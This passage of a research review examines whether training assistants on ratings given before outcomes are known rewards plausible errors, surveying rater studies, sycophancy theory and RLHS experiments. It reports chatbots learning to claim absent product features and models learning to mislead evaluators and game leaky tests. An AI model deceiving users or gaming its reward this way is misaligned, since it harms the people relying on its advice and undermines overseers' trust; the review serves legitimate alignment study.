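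Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Collapse could follow even when false approvals were rare at first, because the model learned to cause more of them. Similarly, with user ratings, a developer might measure $J$ on today's answers and find it safely positive, but it could then fall as the assistant learned to make its wrong answers more convincing. The 18% threshold in the worked example would rise as the plausibility gap grew.

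A reward model can learn even a small bias if it is consistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example, using a Bradley-Terry model, in which a bias raises raters' preference for one of two answers from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits those choices exactly will score that answer 0.12 points higher than the other, and adding more comparisons from the same raters will not shrink the difference.

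### A formal condition for the third premise

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give an exact condition for when training increases a bad habit in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They start from the idealized result of training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes toward high rewards. The first theorem is that training makes a trait more common if and only if the trait has a positive covariance with $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's answers. When $\beta$ is small, this condition reduces to whether answers with the trait earn a higher mean reward than answers without it.

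The paper is about sycophancy, but its theorem holds for any trait, including being confident and wrong. It therefore gives a formal condition for the third premise and applies to the worked example. Suppose the reward is the approval rate, $\beta$ is 10, and the starting model gives the confident wrong answer half the time. At a check rate of 0.9, training reduces the share of wrong answers to less than 0.1%. At a check rate of 0.1, training raises it to 71%, or lowers it to 29% if there is no plausibility gap.

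The condition also shows where the third premise fails. If the starting model gives the wrong answer only 5% of the time, the same biased reward raises that rate to about 11%, a much smaller change. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge.

Gentle training can still make wrong answers rarer when raters usually prefer them, because its effect under a Bradley-Terry reward model depends on the average log-odds of preferring them. A few lopsided losses can therefore outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose wrong answers win 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair the wrong answer is so absurd that 99% of raters reject it. The average log-odds is then slightly negative, so gentle training would make wrong answers rarer overall.

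To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

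They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because people who hold a false belief tend to like answers that agree with it. This would make user ratings riskier than annotator preferences, but they don't test the conjecture.

The best evidence against the third premise comes from programming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on unit tests that let some wrong programs through with training on stricter tests. The leaky tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, and close to half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. Yet the two models' accuracy on new problems differed by no more than a small margin set in advance, so rewarding errors evidently doesn't always teach a model to make them.

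This is reassuring about noise but less so about ratings in slow-verifiable domains. Leaky tests still pass correct programs more often than wrong ones, so $J$ stays positive, and Rad and colleagues' model predicts that wrong answers will still decline. With unchecked ratings, $J$ may be negative. A direct test would train two copies of an assistant on the same mixture of rewards, except that only one copy's mixture would include early user ratings, and compare how often each is right. The ratings would need a realistic weight, because a small biased reward may do little when several others favor correct answers.

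### Two meanings of "bias toward fast domains"

Suppose an assistant gets much better at programming over a year but only slightly better at law. This may be because user ratings reward correct answers in programming but convincing ones in law. Or the developer may have put more people, data and computing power into programming. "Bias toward fast domains" can describe either explanation, but only the first depends on the four premises.

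Developers have good reasons to favor fast domains regardless of user ratings. Gupta and Joshi point out that automatic checks are cheap and need no human annotators. Developers are now extending training based on such checks from mathematics and programming to medicine and open-ended writing, using written grading criteria and AI judges instead of answer keys.

The two explanations imply different remedies. If the problem is too little training on legal questions, more should help, even with the present ratings. But if the ratings favor plausible errors, more training on those ratings would make the legal answers worse.

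The fourth premise needs the first meaning, and several other possible causes have to be ruled out. One is the difference in users' expertise, and another is that legal questions may simply be harder. Most of what a model learns about programming may also come from automatic checks, which would create a gap between the domains even if ratings did no harm in either. And because one reward model usually scores every domain, what it learns from ratings in one may carry over to another. A preference for confident answers could spread from law to code, or a preference for correct ones from code to law, and either would narrow the gap.

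A convincing test would hold these things constant and change only when users rate the answers. Researchers could train one copy of an assistant on ratings that users gave immediately, and another on ratings that the same users gave the same answers after learning the outcome. Both copies would get equal amounts of training in each domain. If the later ratings improved accuracy much more in law than in programming, latency would be the likely cause. If they improved both equally, or neither, the fourth premise would be wrong even if the other three were right.

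## Whether people rate plausible but wrong answers highly

The worked example used an invented figure, in which users who hadn't checked favored the confident wrong answer by 20 points. To measure the real gap, researchers need people to rate a mix of right and wrong answers without looking anything up, and someone else to establish which answers are right. The approval rate of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones could be called the unchecked lead. It is −20 points in the worked example, and early ratings can reward errors only when it is negative.

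Few studies report both how often people accept an AI's correct answers and how often they accept its incorrect ones. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who believes everything accepts every answer, right or wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured both rates with different kinds of explanation attached to the answers. Compared with showing the solution by itself, only one kind of explanation led people to accept more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones. Most other studies compare AI models with human professionals or vary the style of an answer, so they test the second premise less directly than their titles suggest.

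### Medical answers

The most direct support for the premise comes from medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. *NEJM AI* published the study as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). In the main rating experiment, 96 laypeople each read ten questions, with one answer per question, and imagined themselves as the patient. They didn't know who had written the answers.

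| Answer | Called it valid | Trustworthy (1–5) | Complete and satisfying (1–5) | Would follow it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. But the answers differed in writing as well as accuracy. The doctors on HealthTap wrote in a hurry (one reply begins "Basics: If the kid feeds vigorously"), and participants found their answers harder to understand than either kind of AI answer. AI replies also tend to come across as more empathetic. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies and found that raters scored AI replies about one standard deviation higher on empathy than the comparison replies.

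Training compares an assistant's answers with one another, so the relevant comparison is between the two AI rows. The accurate answers scored higher on every measure, but the unchecked lead was only 8 points. Shekar and colleagues report significant differences between accurate AI answers and doctors' answers, but not between accurate and inaccurate AI answers.

"Low accuracy" also covers more than wrong answers. Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, rated whether each AI answer was accurate as Yes (3 points), Maybe (2) or No (1). An answer with 9 points or fewer out of 12 counted as low accuracy, so the group included answers that got three Maybes and a Yes. The physicians also knew they were judging an AI. In a follow-up, six other physicians judged AI and doctors' answers without knowing which was which and found no significant difference in accuracy.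 Three of the original four, who did know, marked the AI answers significantly lower. Some of the 44% of answers in the low-accuracy group may therefore have been good, in which case the real unchecked lead was probably larger than 8 points.

In one exchange from the study, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". GPT-3's answer probably sounds more careful to someone without medical training.

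The physicians judged these answers by reading them, without waiting to see what happened to a patient. The lay raters lacked the expertise to do this. They might have rated the answers more accurately after following the advice, but the experiment did not test that.

The main evidence on the other side is also medical. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's high fever. Ten of the chatbot's answers were accurate and five were not. On average, 75% of participants agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was, so the unchecked lead was about 53 points. The lowest agreement for any accurate answer was 62%, well above the highest for any inaccurate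 one, 36%. Inaccuracy lowered trust by two points on a seven-point scale, while age, health literacy and earlier use of medical chatbots made no significant difference.

It makes a large difference which of the two studies is closer to the truth. In the worked example, with one user in ten checking, the right answer trailed by 9 points overall. Replacing the invented unchecked lead with the 8 points from Shekar and colleagues puts it about 16 points ahead, and the 53 points from Denecke and Gabarron put it about 57 ahead. (Calling an answer valid or accurate isn't the same as clicking a thumbs-up, so this is only a rough translation.)

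The studies' results probably differ because they used different kinds of errors. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write inaccurate answers on purpose, and some were crude. One was that a user with worsening heartburn should ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous, and only 11% of participants thought that was accurate. More participants, 36%, believed the inaccurate answer that attributed a headache with visual disturbance to "eye strain or dehydration" and suggested rest and water, which is roughly what a friend might say. GPT-3's errors, by contrast, were unintended and occurred while it was answering real patients.

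Errors in a deployed assistant should look more like GPT-3's than like the heartburn answer. If people reject absurd answers, training on their ratings will remove those first and leave the errors that people didn't notice. The lead is therefore likely to be smaller than 53 points for an assistant that has already been through several rounds of training.

The study has other weaknesses that bias it in the same direction. Everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, so participants may have become more suspicious as they went along. Each page also included a direct question about whether the advice was accurate, which encourages more scrutiny than a thumbs-up button does. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which answers were accurate without having a clinician check. Like the GPT-3 experiment, theirs included no later outcome, so it measures how well laypeople judge answers without expertise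 but not how much waiting would help them.

### Confident tone

The second premise doesn't depend on confidence making wrong answers plausible, but that is the usual explanation and the one used in the worked example. Much of the evidence for this explanation dates from 2023 and involves models that are now long out of date. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers then marked the errors they noticed, while the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error as a standard for comparison.

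The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive text. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers counted fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less. In this case, people found the more accurate answers less plausible. A separate group of raters gave assertive answers higher scores for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), although better answers may also sound more assertive. In another part of the study, factual errors lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals to answer did.

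Like confidence, agreement with the user can raise the rating of a wrong answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed people a common misconception and asked them to choose between a reply that corrected it and a well-written reply that endorsed it. People mostly chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

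Later work has complicated the picture for tone. Denecke and Gabarron found that it made little difference whether a medical answer was worded confidently or tentatively. Their five inaccurate answers even go against the usual explanation:

| Inaccurate answer about | Wording | Agreed it was accurate | How confident it sounded (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | Tentative | 36% | 4.3 |
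| Chest pain | Tentative | 27% | 3.9 |
| Rash | Confident | 22% | 4.0 |
| Child with high fever | Confident | 17% | 4.0 |
| Heartburn | Confident | 11% | 4.0 |

Participants believed both of the tentative wrong answers more often than any of the confident ones. But the five answers addressed five different complaints, so their content could easily explain this. A bigger problem is that participants didn't notice the difference in tone. Across all 15 exchanges, the answers written to sound confident scored an average of 4.9 for confidence, and the tentative ones scored 5.0. Participants' confidence scores followed accuracy instead, with every accurate answer above 4.8 and every inaccurate one below 4.3. The study is good evidence that laypeople can spot some bad advice, but weak evidence that a confident tone doesn't matter, because it hardly varied the tone that people perceived. Hosking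 and colleagues did vary it, and confirmed with a third group of raters that people noticed the difference.

The cautious answers were extreme, however. The models had instructions to be "defensive" and to write as if they didn't know the topic, and one answered a request for a sloe gin recipe by explaining how to make ordinary gin. Good advice can express uncertainty without sounding incompetent, and an experiment on financial advice suggests that people may prefer advice that does.

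### Legal and financial advice

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, wrote advice for eight financial decisions, such as whether to pay off credit card debt or how to build emergency savings. They wrote three versions of each piece, in the voices of a neutral AI assistant, a certified financial planner and a member of an online forum. The planner sounded professional and measured and set out the trade-offs, while the forum member was chatty and drew on personal experience. All three versions gave the same facts, figures and final recommendation. Each of the 285 US participants rated four pieces of advice, then ranked the three versions of a piece about a decision they hadn't seen before.

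Of the 92 participants who saw the advice without a source label, 47.8% ranked the planner's version first, 31.5% the forum member's and 20.7% the AI assistant's. Since all three versions recommended the same thing, the rankings differed because of style alone. About half of all participants said that the acknowledgment of risks and uncertainties influenced their ranking, and only 7% mentioned the stated source. So people don't always penalize hedging, although the worked example assumed they would. They may prefer hedges that sound like a professional's.

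Because no version was wrong, the experiment doesn't show whether a professional style would outweigh an error. It does show that style can decide which of two equally good answers people prefer. An assistant that learns to favor a measured tone only in such cases won't become less accurate, but it may use the same tone when it is wrong.

Kapadia and colleagues also varied whether an established financial principle could settle the decision. People worried less about harm when a principle could settle it, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that having such a principle changed how strongly trust depended on people's impressions of the writing, the risks and the source. This kind of verifiability differs from latency because the return on a long-term investment takes years to arrive whether or not a principle covers it. Participants rated advice to a fictional person and never saw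 a return.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), a well-known study in law, compared answers from ChatGPT and specialist lawyers to the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law in Britain. Each participant read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them. Fifty people who didn't know the source of each answer gave ChatGPT 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. A second group of 78 gave them 7.08 and 6.82. Another fifty, who were shown the source, rated the two nearly the same. When 110 other people tried to tell whether ChatGPT or a lawyer had written unlabeled answers, they did slightly better than chance.

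Nobody assessed whether the advice was correct, so the study shows that laypeople would rather act on ChatGPT's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they can't see the source, but not that they would rather act on wrong advice. The omission matters in one example from the materials, where a user asked about a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted that name and explained that the section forbids obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed that the user meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaking traffic orders for a particular road. A reader who doesn't know the statutes has no reason to prefer the lawyer's answer, which also opens by quibbling over whether the father "rode" or drove.

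ChatGPT's answers were shorter but harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken the complex language as a sign of quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge and warn against certainty, while AI models often sound overconfident. Any of these could explain the preference, as could better advice from ChatGPT on some questions. As with the medical answers, a specialist could have caught a misidentified statute on reading it, so readers' lack of expertise is enough to explain a missed error, even without feedback latency.

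Expertise may not be enough to catch errors in plausible answers, and programmers offer a partial test. Hosking and colleagues cite Kabir and colleagues (2023), who found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to software questions contained errors, but that people still preferred them to human-written answers 39% of the time. Although people chose the human answers more often, readers can evidently miss an error even in a field where running the code might expose it in seconds.

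### How firmly raters hold their views

All these experiments depend on the assumption that a rating reflects something the rater believes. Wu tested this assumption with a trick that psychologists first used with photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair, as annotators do. On a fifth of the trials, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, labeled it as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

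In one case, a participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The next page instead showed the rival response, with its claim that Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised it for providing "specific and accurate information". In other cases, people wrote reasons that fitted their original choice but didn't mention the swap, so some of them probably remembered more than they reported. The page also showed only one response, so people had to remember the other to notice the swap.

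The experiment suggests that people often choose between two unfamiliar texts with so little conviction that they will defend the opposite choice a moment later, and that "accurate" can be a reason they supply afterwards. It doesn't show that they prefer wrong answers. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. If something consistent, such as length or tone, influences such choices, they add bias to training as well as noise. Whether users are as easily swayed about their own leases and symptoms is unknown, because Wu's participants, like those in the other experiments, were reading about someone else's problem.

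### Ratings compared with later outcomes

Every experiment so far either compared ratings with an expert's or researcher's verdict or had no such comparison, and none checked the ratings against later outcomes. Research on doctors and teachers has done so, but it used ratings of people and courses rather than of answers.

In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Fenton, Jerant and colleagues used a national survey in which about 52,000 American adults rated their doctors' communication and their care overall. They also tracked deaths among about 36,000 of these adults over an average of about four years. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter. The most satisfied patients also spent more on care and prescription drugs. One explanation is that doctors can satisfy patients by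 giving them tests and treatments they ask for but don't need.

Sick people see their doctors more and may be more grateful to them, which could explain the association. Fenton and colleagues found that the association got stronger when they left out people in poor health or with several chronic diseases. This counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a survey can't measure everything that makes someone ill. Xu and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed the survey and argued that the result was sensitive to which deaths were counted, since medical care can't prevent many of them, and to changes in people's ratings from one year to the next. By contrast, Glickman and colleagues (2010) studied heart attack patients at 25 US hospitals and found that fewer died in the hospitals with more satisfied patients.

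This is weak evidence for the second premise. The patients weren't rating a particular piece of advice, they weren't randomly assigned to doctors, and many causes of death are beyond any doctor's control. The evidence also can't separate the effect of latency from that of patients' lack of expertise, since a patient may never learn that a scan was unnecessary.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, analyzed the records of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. Students there don't choose their professors for compulsory introductory courses but are assigned to them at random. All sections take the same exams, and the students then go on to compulsory advanced courses, so the study could measure a professor's effect on grades in both the introductory course and the courses that build on it. Professors whose students did unusually well in the introductory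 course received better student evaluations, but their students tended to do worse in the later courses. Less experienced professors were more likely to fit this pattern. They may have taught closer to the exam, while more experienced professors taught for a deeper understanding that helped only in the next course.

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found much the same at Bocconi University in Milan, which had also assigned students to classes at random. In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, they measured each teacher's effectiveness by how well the teacher's students did in later courses. The more effective teachers got worse evaluations. Ratings also varied with the weather, which suggests that students were partly reporting how pleasant the experience had been. Ratings matched effectiveness more closely in classes with a larger share of very able students.

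This evidence comes from only two universities, and ratings elsewhere may be unrelated to learning rather than negatively related to it. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) reviewed studies of courses taught in several parallel sections and concluded that student ratings had essentially no relationship with learning. Most of those studies measured learning by an exam in the same course, though, and at the Air Force Academy the students of highly rated professors fell behind only in later courses. Students may also have good reasons to mark down a demanding professor, such as a heavy workload, even when they judge correctly how much they learned.

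These two studies closely resemble the situation in the latency argument. People rate something early, based on how well it seems to be going, and a later outcome reverses the ranking. But the studies combine three of the obstacles to a good rating. The later courses hadn't happened yet when students filled in their evaluations. The students were also novices in the subject, and the finding about able students suggests that this mattered. And a student who struggles in second-semester calculus can't easily tell whether to blame the first-semester professor. Carrell and West could trace the effect only because they had thousands of randomly assigned students to compare. The evaluations might have been no better if the academy had collected them a year later.

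*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared students' ratings of their learning with test scores collected only minutes later. Each of 149 introductory physics students at Harvard attended a polished lecture on one topic and solved problems in small groups on another. Both methods used the same material, and the researchers randomized which group of students got which method for each topic. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a test. They scored about half a standard deviation higher after the problem-solving class but felt they had learned less. The researchers think that a fluent lecture makes the material feel easy, and that students take the effort of working on problems as a sign that they aren't learning.

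Half a standard deviation in the wrong direction is a large reversal, and it appeared without a long delay. It may not be typical, since the students were more used to lectures and each method got only one class session per topic, so unfamiliarity could explain some of their discomfort. But it is the clearest of these cases in which ratings given before a check favored the worse option, and the same students rated both methods.

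This study also comes nearest to isolating latency. Judging one's own grasp of physics takes expertise, but reading a test score doesn't, so students could have compared the two methods far better a few minutes later. The study didn't collect a second round of ratings after students had seen their scores. A hindsight rating, given after the rater has learned the outcome, would show how much of the reversal was due to the wait. If students still preferred the lecture after seeing that it had taught them less, they would be rating something other than learning, and collecting ratings later wouldn't fix that.

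The same addition would be easy to make in experiments with AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed questions with an advisor that might have had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Afterwards they estimated how often it had said incorrect things, and reported how much they had studied physics, logic, probability theory, ethics and public policy. The researchers then showed them the correct answers next to their own. If participants rated the advisor again at that point, the change in their ratings would measure the effect of learning the truth. Comparing people who had studied the subject with people who hadn't would measure how much of that effect expertise could have had from the start.

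## Experiments that train on ratings given before the outcome

People can rate bad advice highly when they don't yet know how it turned out. These ratings harm an assistant's users only if the third premise also holds, that training on them changes how the assistant behaves. Several research teams have tested this premise by training models on ratings from real or simulated people who couldn't properly check the answers, then separately measuring the quality of the models' answers.

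In *RLHS* (short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closest to isolating feedback latency. They trained some chatbots on ratings given right after a conversation and others on hindsight ratings, given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome.

### A shop with hidden product features

In the main setting, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and often wants the cheapest one that has it. The shop offers three televisions. Its chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each, some of them marked as unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about everything else. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the televisions or nothing. Two other settings, with restaurants and online courses, work the same way.

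Liang and colleagues used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B to play the customers, and trained two smaller Llama models as chatbots. For each setting they generated 10,000 training comparisons, in which a simulated customer dealt with two shops and chose the one with the better service. The customer chose right after the conversations in one condition, and in the other only after finding out whether the purchase met the requirement.

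The researchers also scored each purchase by its true utility, which doesn't depend on what the customer thought of it. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price at which the customer could have got the feature, divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

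Training on immediate ratings left customers more satisfied but worse off. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the Llama-2-7B chatbot's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. On average, customers would have been better off buying nothing. The version trained on hindsight ratings reached a utility of 0.18. The pattern was the same in the restaurant and course settings.

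The rating form reserved its top score for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", so the simulated customers had instructions to reward accuracy but no way to judge it.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examined what the chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to say. For the cheapest product in each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, the researchers varied the chatbot's table entry for the feature the customer wanted, then counted how often the chatbot claimed the product had it.

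| Feature in the chatbot's table | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the chatbot's claim that the product had the feature was fairly good evidence that it did. Afterwards, the chatbot made the claim in most cases, whatever the table showed. The researchers also estimated the chatbot's belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had stopped reporting the facts faithfully, though it hadn't become much more confused about them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

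The odds of a false claim rose about 21-fold when the table left the feature unspecified and about 16-fold when the feature was absent. If this holds elsewhere, the pressure to sound sure is strongest on questions that the assistant can't answer either, which may include many medical and legal questions.

### What real customers thought

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots built on Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and one on hindsight ratings, with 200 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant did one of ten shopping tasks with one of the chatbots, which gave replies the researchers had generated in advance. Participants decided whether to buy a product, then rated the service. Only buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the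 researchers used to measure regret.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 directly measures how learning the outcome changes a rating, because the same people rated the same conversation twice within minutes. Neither lack of expertise nor reluctance to check can explain the drop, since anyone can understand that a television lacks 8K resolution and participants had no way to check before buying. The study of physics lectures at Harvard didn't collect a second round of ratings like this one.

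Before the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left its customers much worse off. A developer looking only at these first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

But a tie is milder than the 20-point preference for the wrong answer in the worked example, and even a small share of checked ratings would put the honest chatbot ahead. The tie may understate the problem, though, because each participant saw only one chatbot. Someone who had asked both about the same television might well have preferred the one that said yes.

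The training used no ratings from real people, so it matters whether simulated customers judge as real ones do. The evidence that they do comes from a separate study, in which 30 people dealt with two shops in each of ten scenarios. The majority chose the same shop as the simulated customer in all ten, and the two made the same purchase decisions 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample. A simulated customer that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios in about 6% of such studies.

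Training on immediate ratings also did some harm on tasks unrelated to shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up information, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings in the shop, but was 58% after training on hindsight ratings. On TrustLLM, a second benchmark, immediate ratings barely changed the average score for avoiding made-up information (0.44 before, 0.43 after), while hindsight ratings raised it to 0.50. If the harm from immediate ratings carries over in this way, it could also lower accuracy in fast-verifiable domains, which would narrow the gap that the fourth premise predicts.

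The experiment can't test the fourth premise, because it has no fast-verifiable domain for comparison. A group of customers who could see every feature before rating would have provided that comparison. The researchers did vary whether customers could see prices, but they don't report the chatbot's honesty about visible prices separately from its honesty about hidden features.

They also didn't vary the length of the delay. The check rate was effectively 0 in one condition and, for buyers, 1 in the other, and the outcome was available within moments in both. The results show what happens when ratings come before the outcome, but not whether a wait of ten years does more harm than a wait of ten minutes. The longer wait should do no more harm if only the check rate matters, but after ten years people may have forgotten the advice, and too much else may have happened for them to trace the result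 to it.

### Why an imperfect simulation can help

An earlier workshop version of *RLHS* described the remedy as delaying the feedback. Simulating the outcome instead avoids the wait, and no one has to suffer the consequences of bad advice to produce training data. But a simulation can be wrong, so a rating based on one isn't obviously better than a rating based on the rater's own guess about the future.

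Liang and colleagues' answer depends on who can influence the prediction. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K resolution, and let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $U(s, z)$ is how well things can be expected to turn out in that world for a customer who acts on that state of mind. The foresight value and the hindsight value of the conversation are then

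$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\, U(s, z) \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\, U(s, z)$$

Here $b(s \mid z)$ is what the customer believes about the world after the conversation, and $P(s)$ is the simulator's estimate, made without seeing the conversation. The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing what the customer believes, for example by claiming that a television has 8K resolution. It can't change $P(s)$ this way, so it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the customer to a purchase that turns out better in the simulation.

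Suppose the simulator reports the wrong outcome one time in five, regardless of what the chatbot said. A customer who bought the right television then sees a good outcome 80% of the time, compared with 20% for one who bought the wrong television. In Rad and colleagues' model, this 60-point difference is a Youden's index of 0.6, so the errors slow training down without reversing it.

An experiment with a weaker simulator supports this. Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes of its own advice less accurately than the 70-billion-parameter model did, but PPO training with its simulations still produced a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings.

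The argument fails if the simulator's errors favor particular answers. Suppose an assistant wrongly predicts that a certain supplement cures back pain. If the same model simulates the outcome, the simulated user takes the supplement and recovers, and the hindsight rating rewards the mistake. This can happen even though the simulator never saw the conversation, because it makes the same error. There was little risk of this in the shop, where a table of product features determined whether a purchase was good. No such table exists for whether a tenant should sign a lease, and a model that could reliably predict the result could already answer most of the tenant's questions.

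A simulation can also leave out part of the outcome. In the version called partial hindsight, customers learned about the product they had bought but not about the ones they had passed over. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight recommended one for $950 as the only suitable choice, although its table listed another with adjustable racks for $770. The customer would have had no reason to complain, because the dishwasher had adjustable racks and they wouldn't have learned about the cheaper one. Real outcomes also leave out the options that the user didn't take.

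How far ahead the simulation has to look depends on how late the important consequences come. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees $N$ steps of the outcome and judges them correctly, the estimated difference in utility between two ways of behaving is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst results possible in a single step, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much each step counts relative to the one before it. Suppose a step is a month, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the results of one month can differ by at most 1 point. The largest possible difference is then 10 points. After the first month's results, the rater's estimate could be off by up to 9 points, after another year by 2.5, and after three years by 0.2. For a pension, where the later years matter most, $\gamma$ would have to be much closer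 to 1 and the error would shrink far more slowly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages.

### A disputed experiment on reading and programming

An earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used real people to judge the trained models. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long texts and another to solve programming problems. For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. It was trained with two reward models, a general one based on votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one based on people's judgments of similar arguments. The programming model got a reward if its program passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4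 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the text, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Their approval rose in every case, and so did the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
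|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. With the general reward model it was about 52% before training and 50% after, no better than guessing between the two options. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought of. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

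Researchers widely cited the study as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2025). While trying to build on the study, they noticed that their trained copies of the question-answering model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

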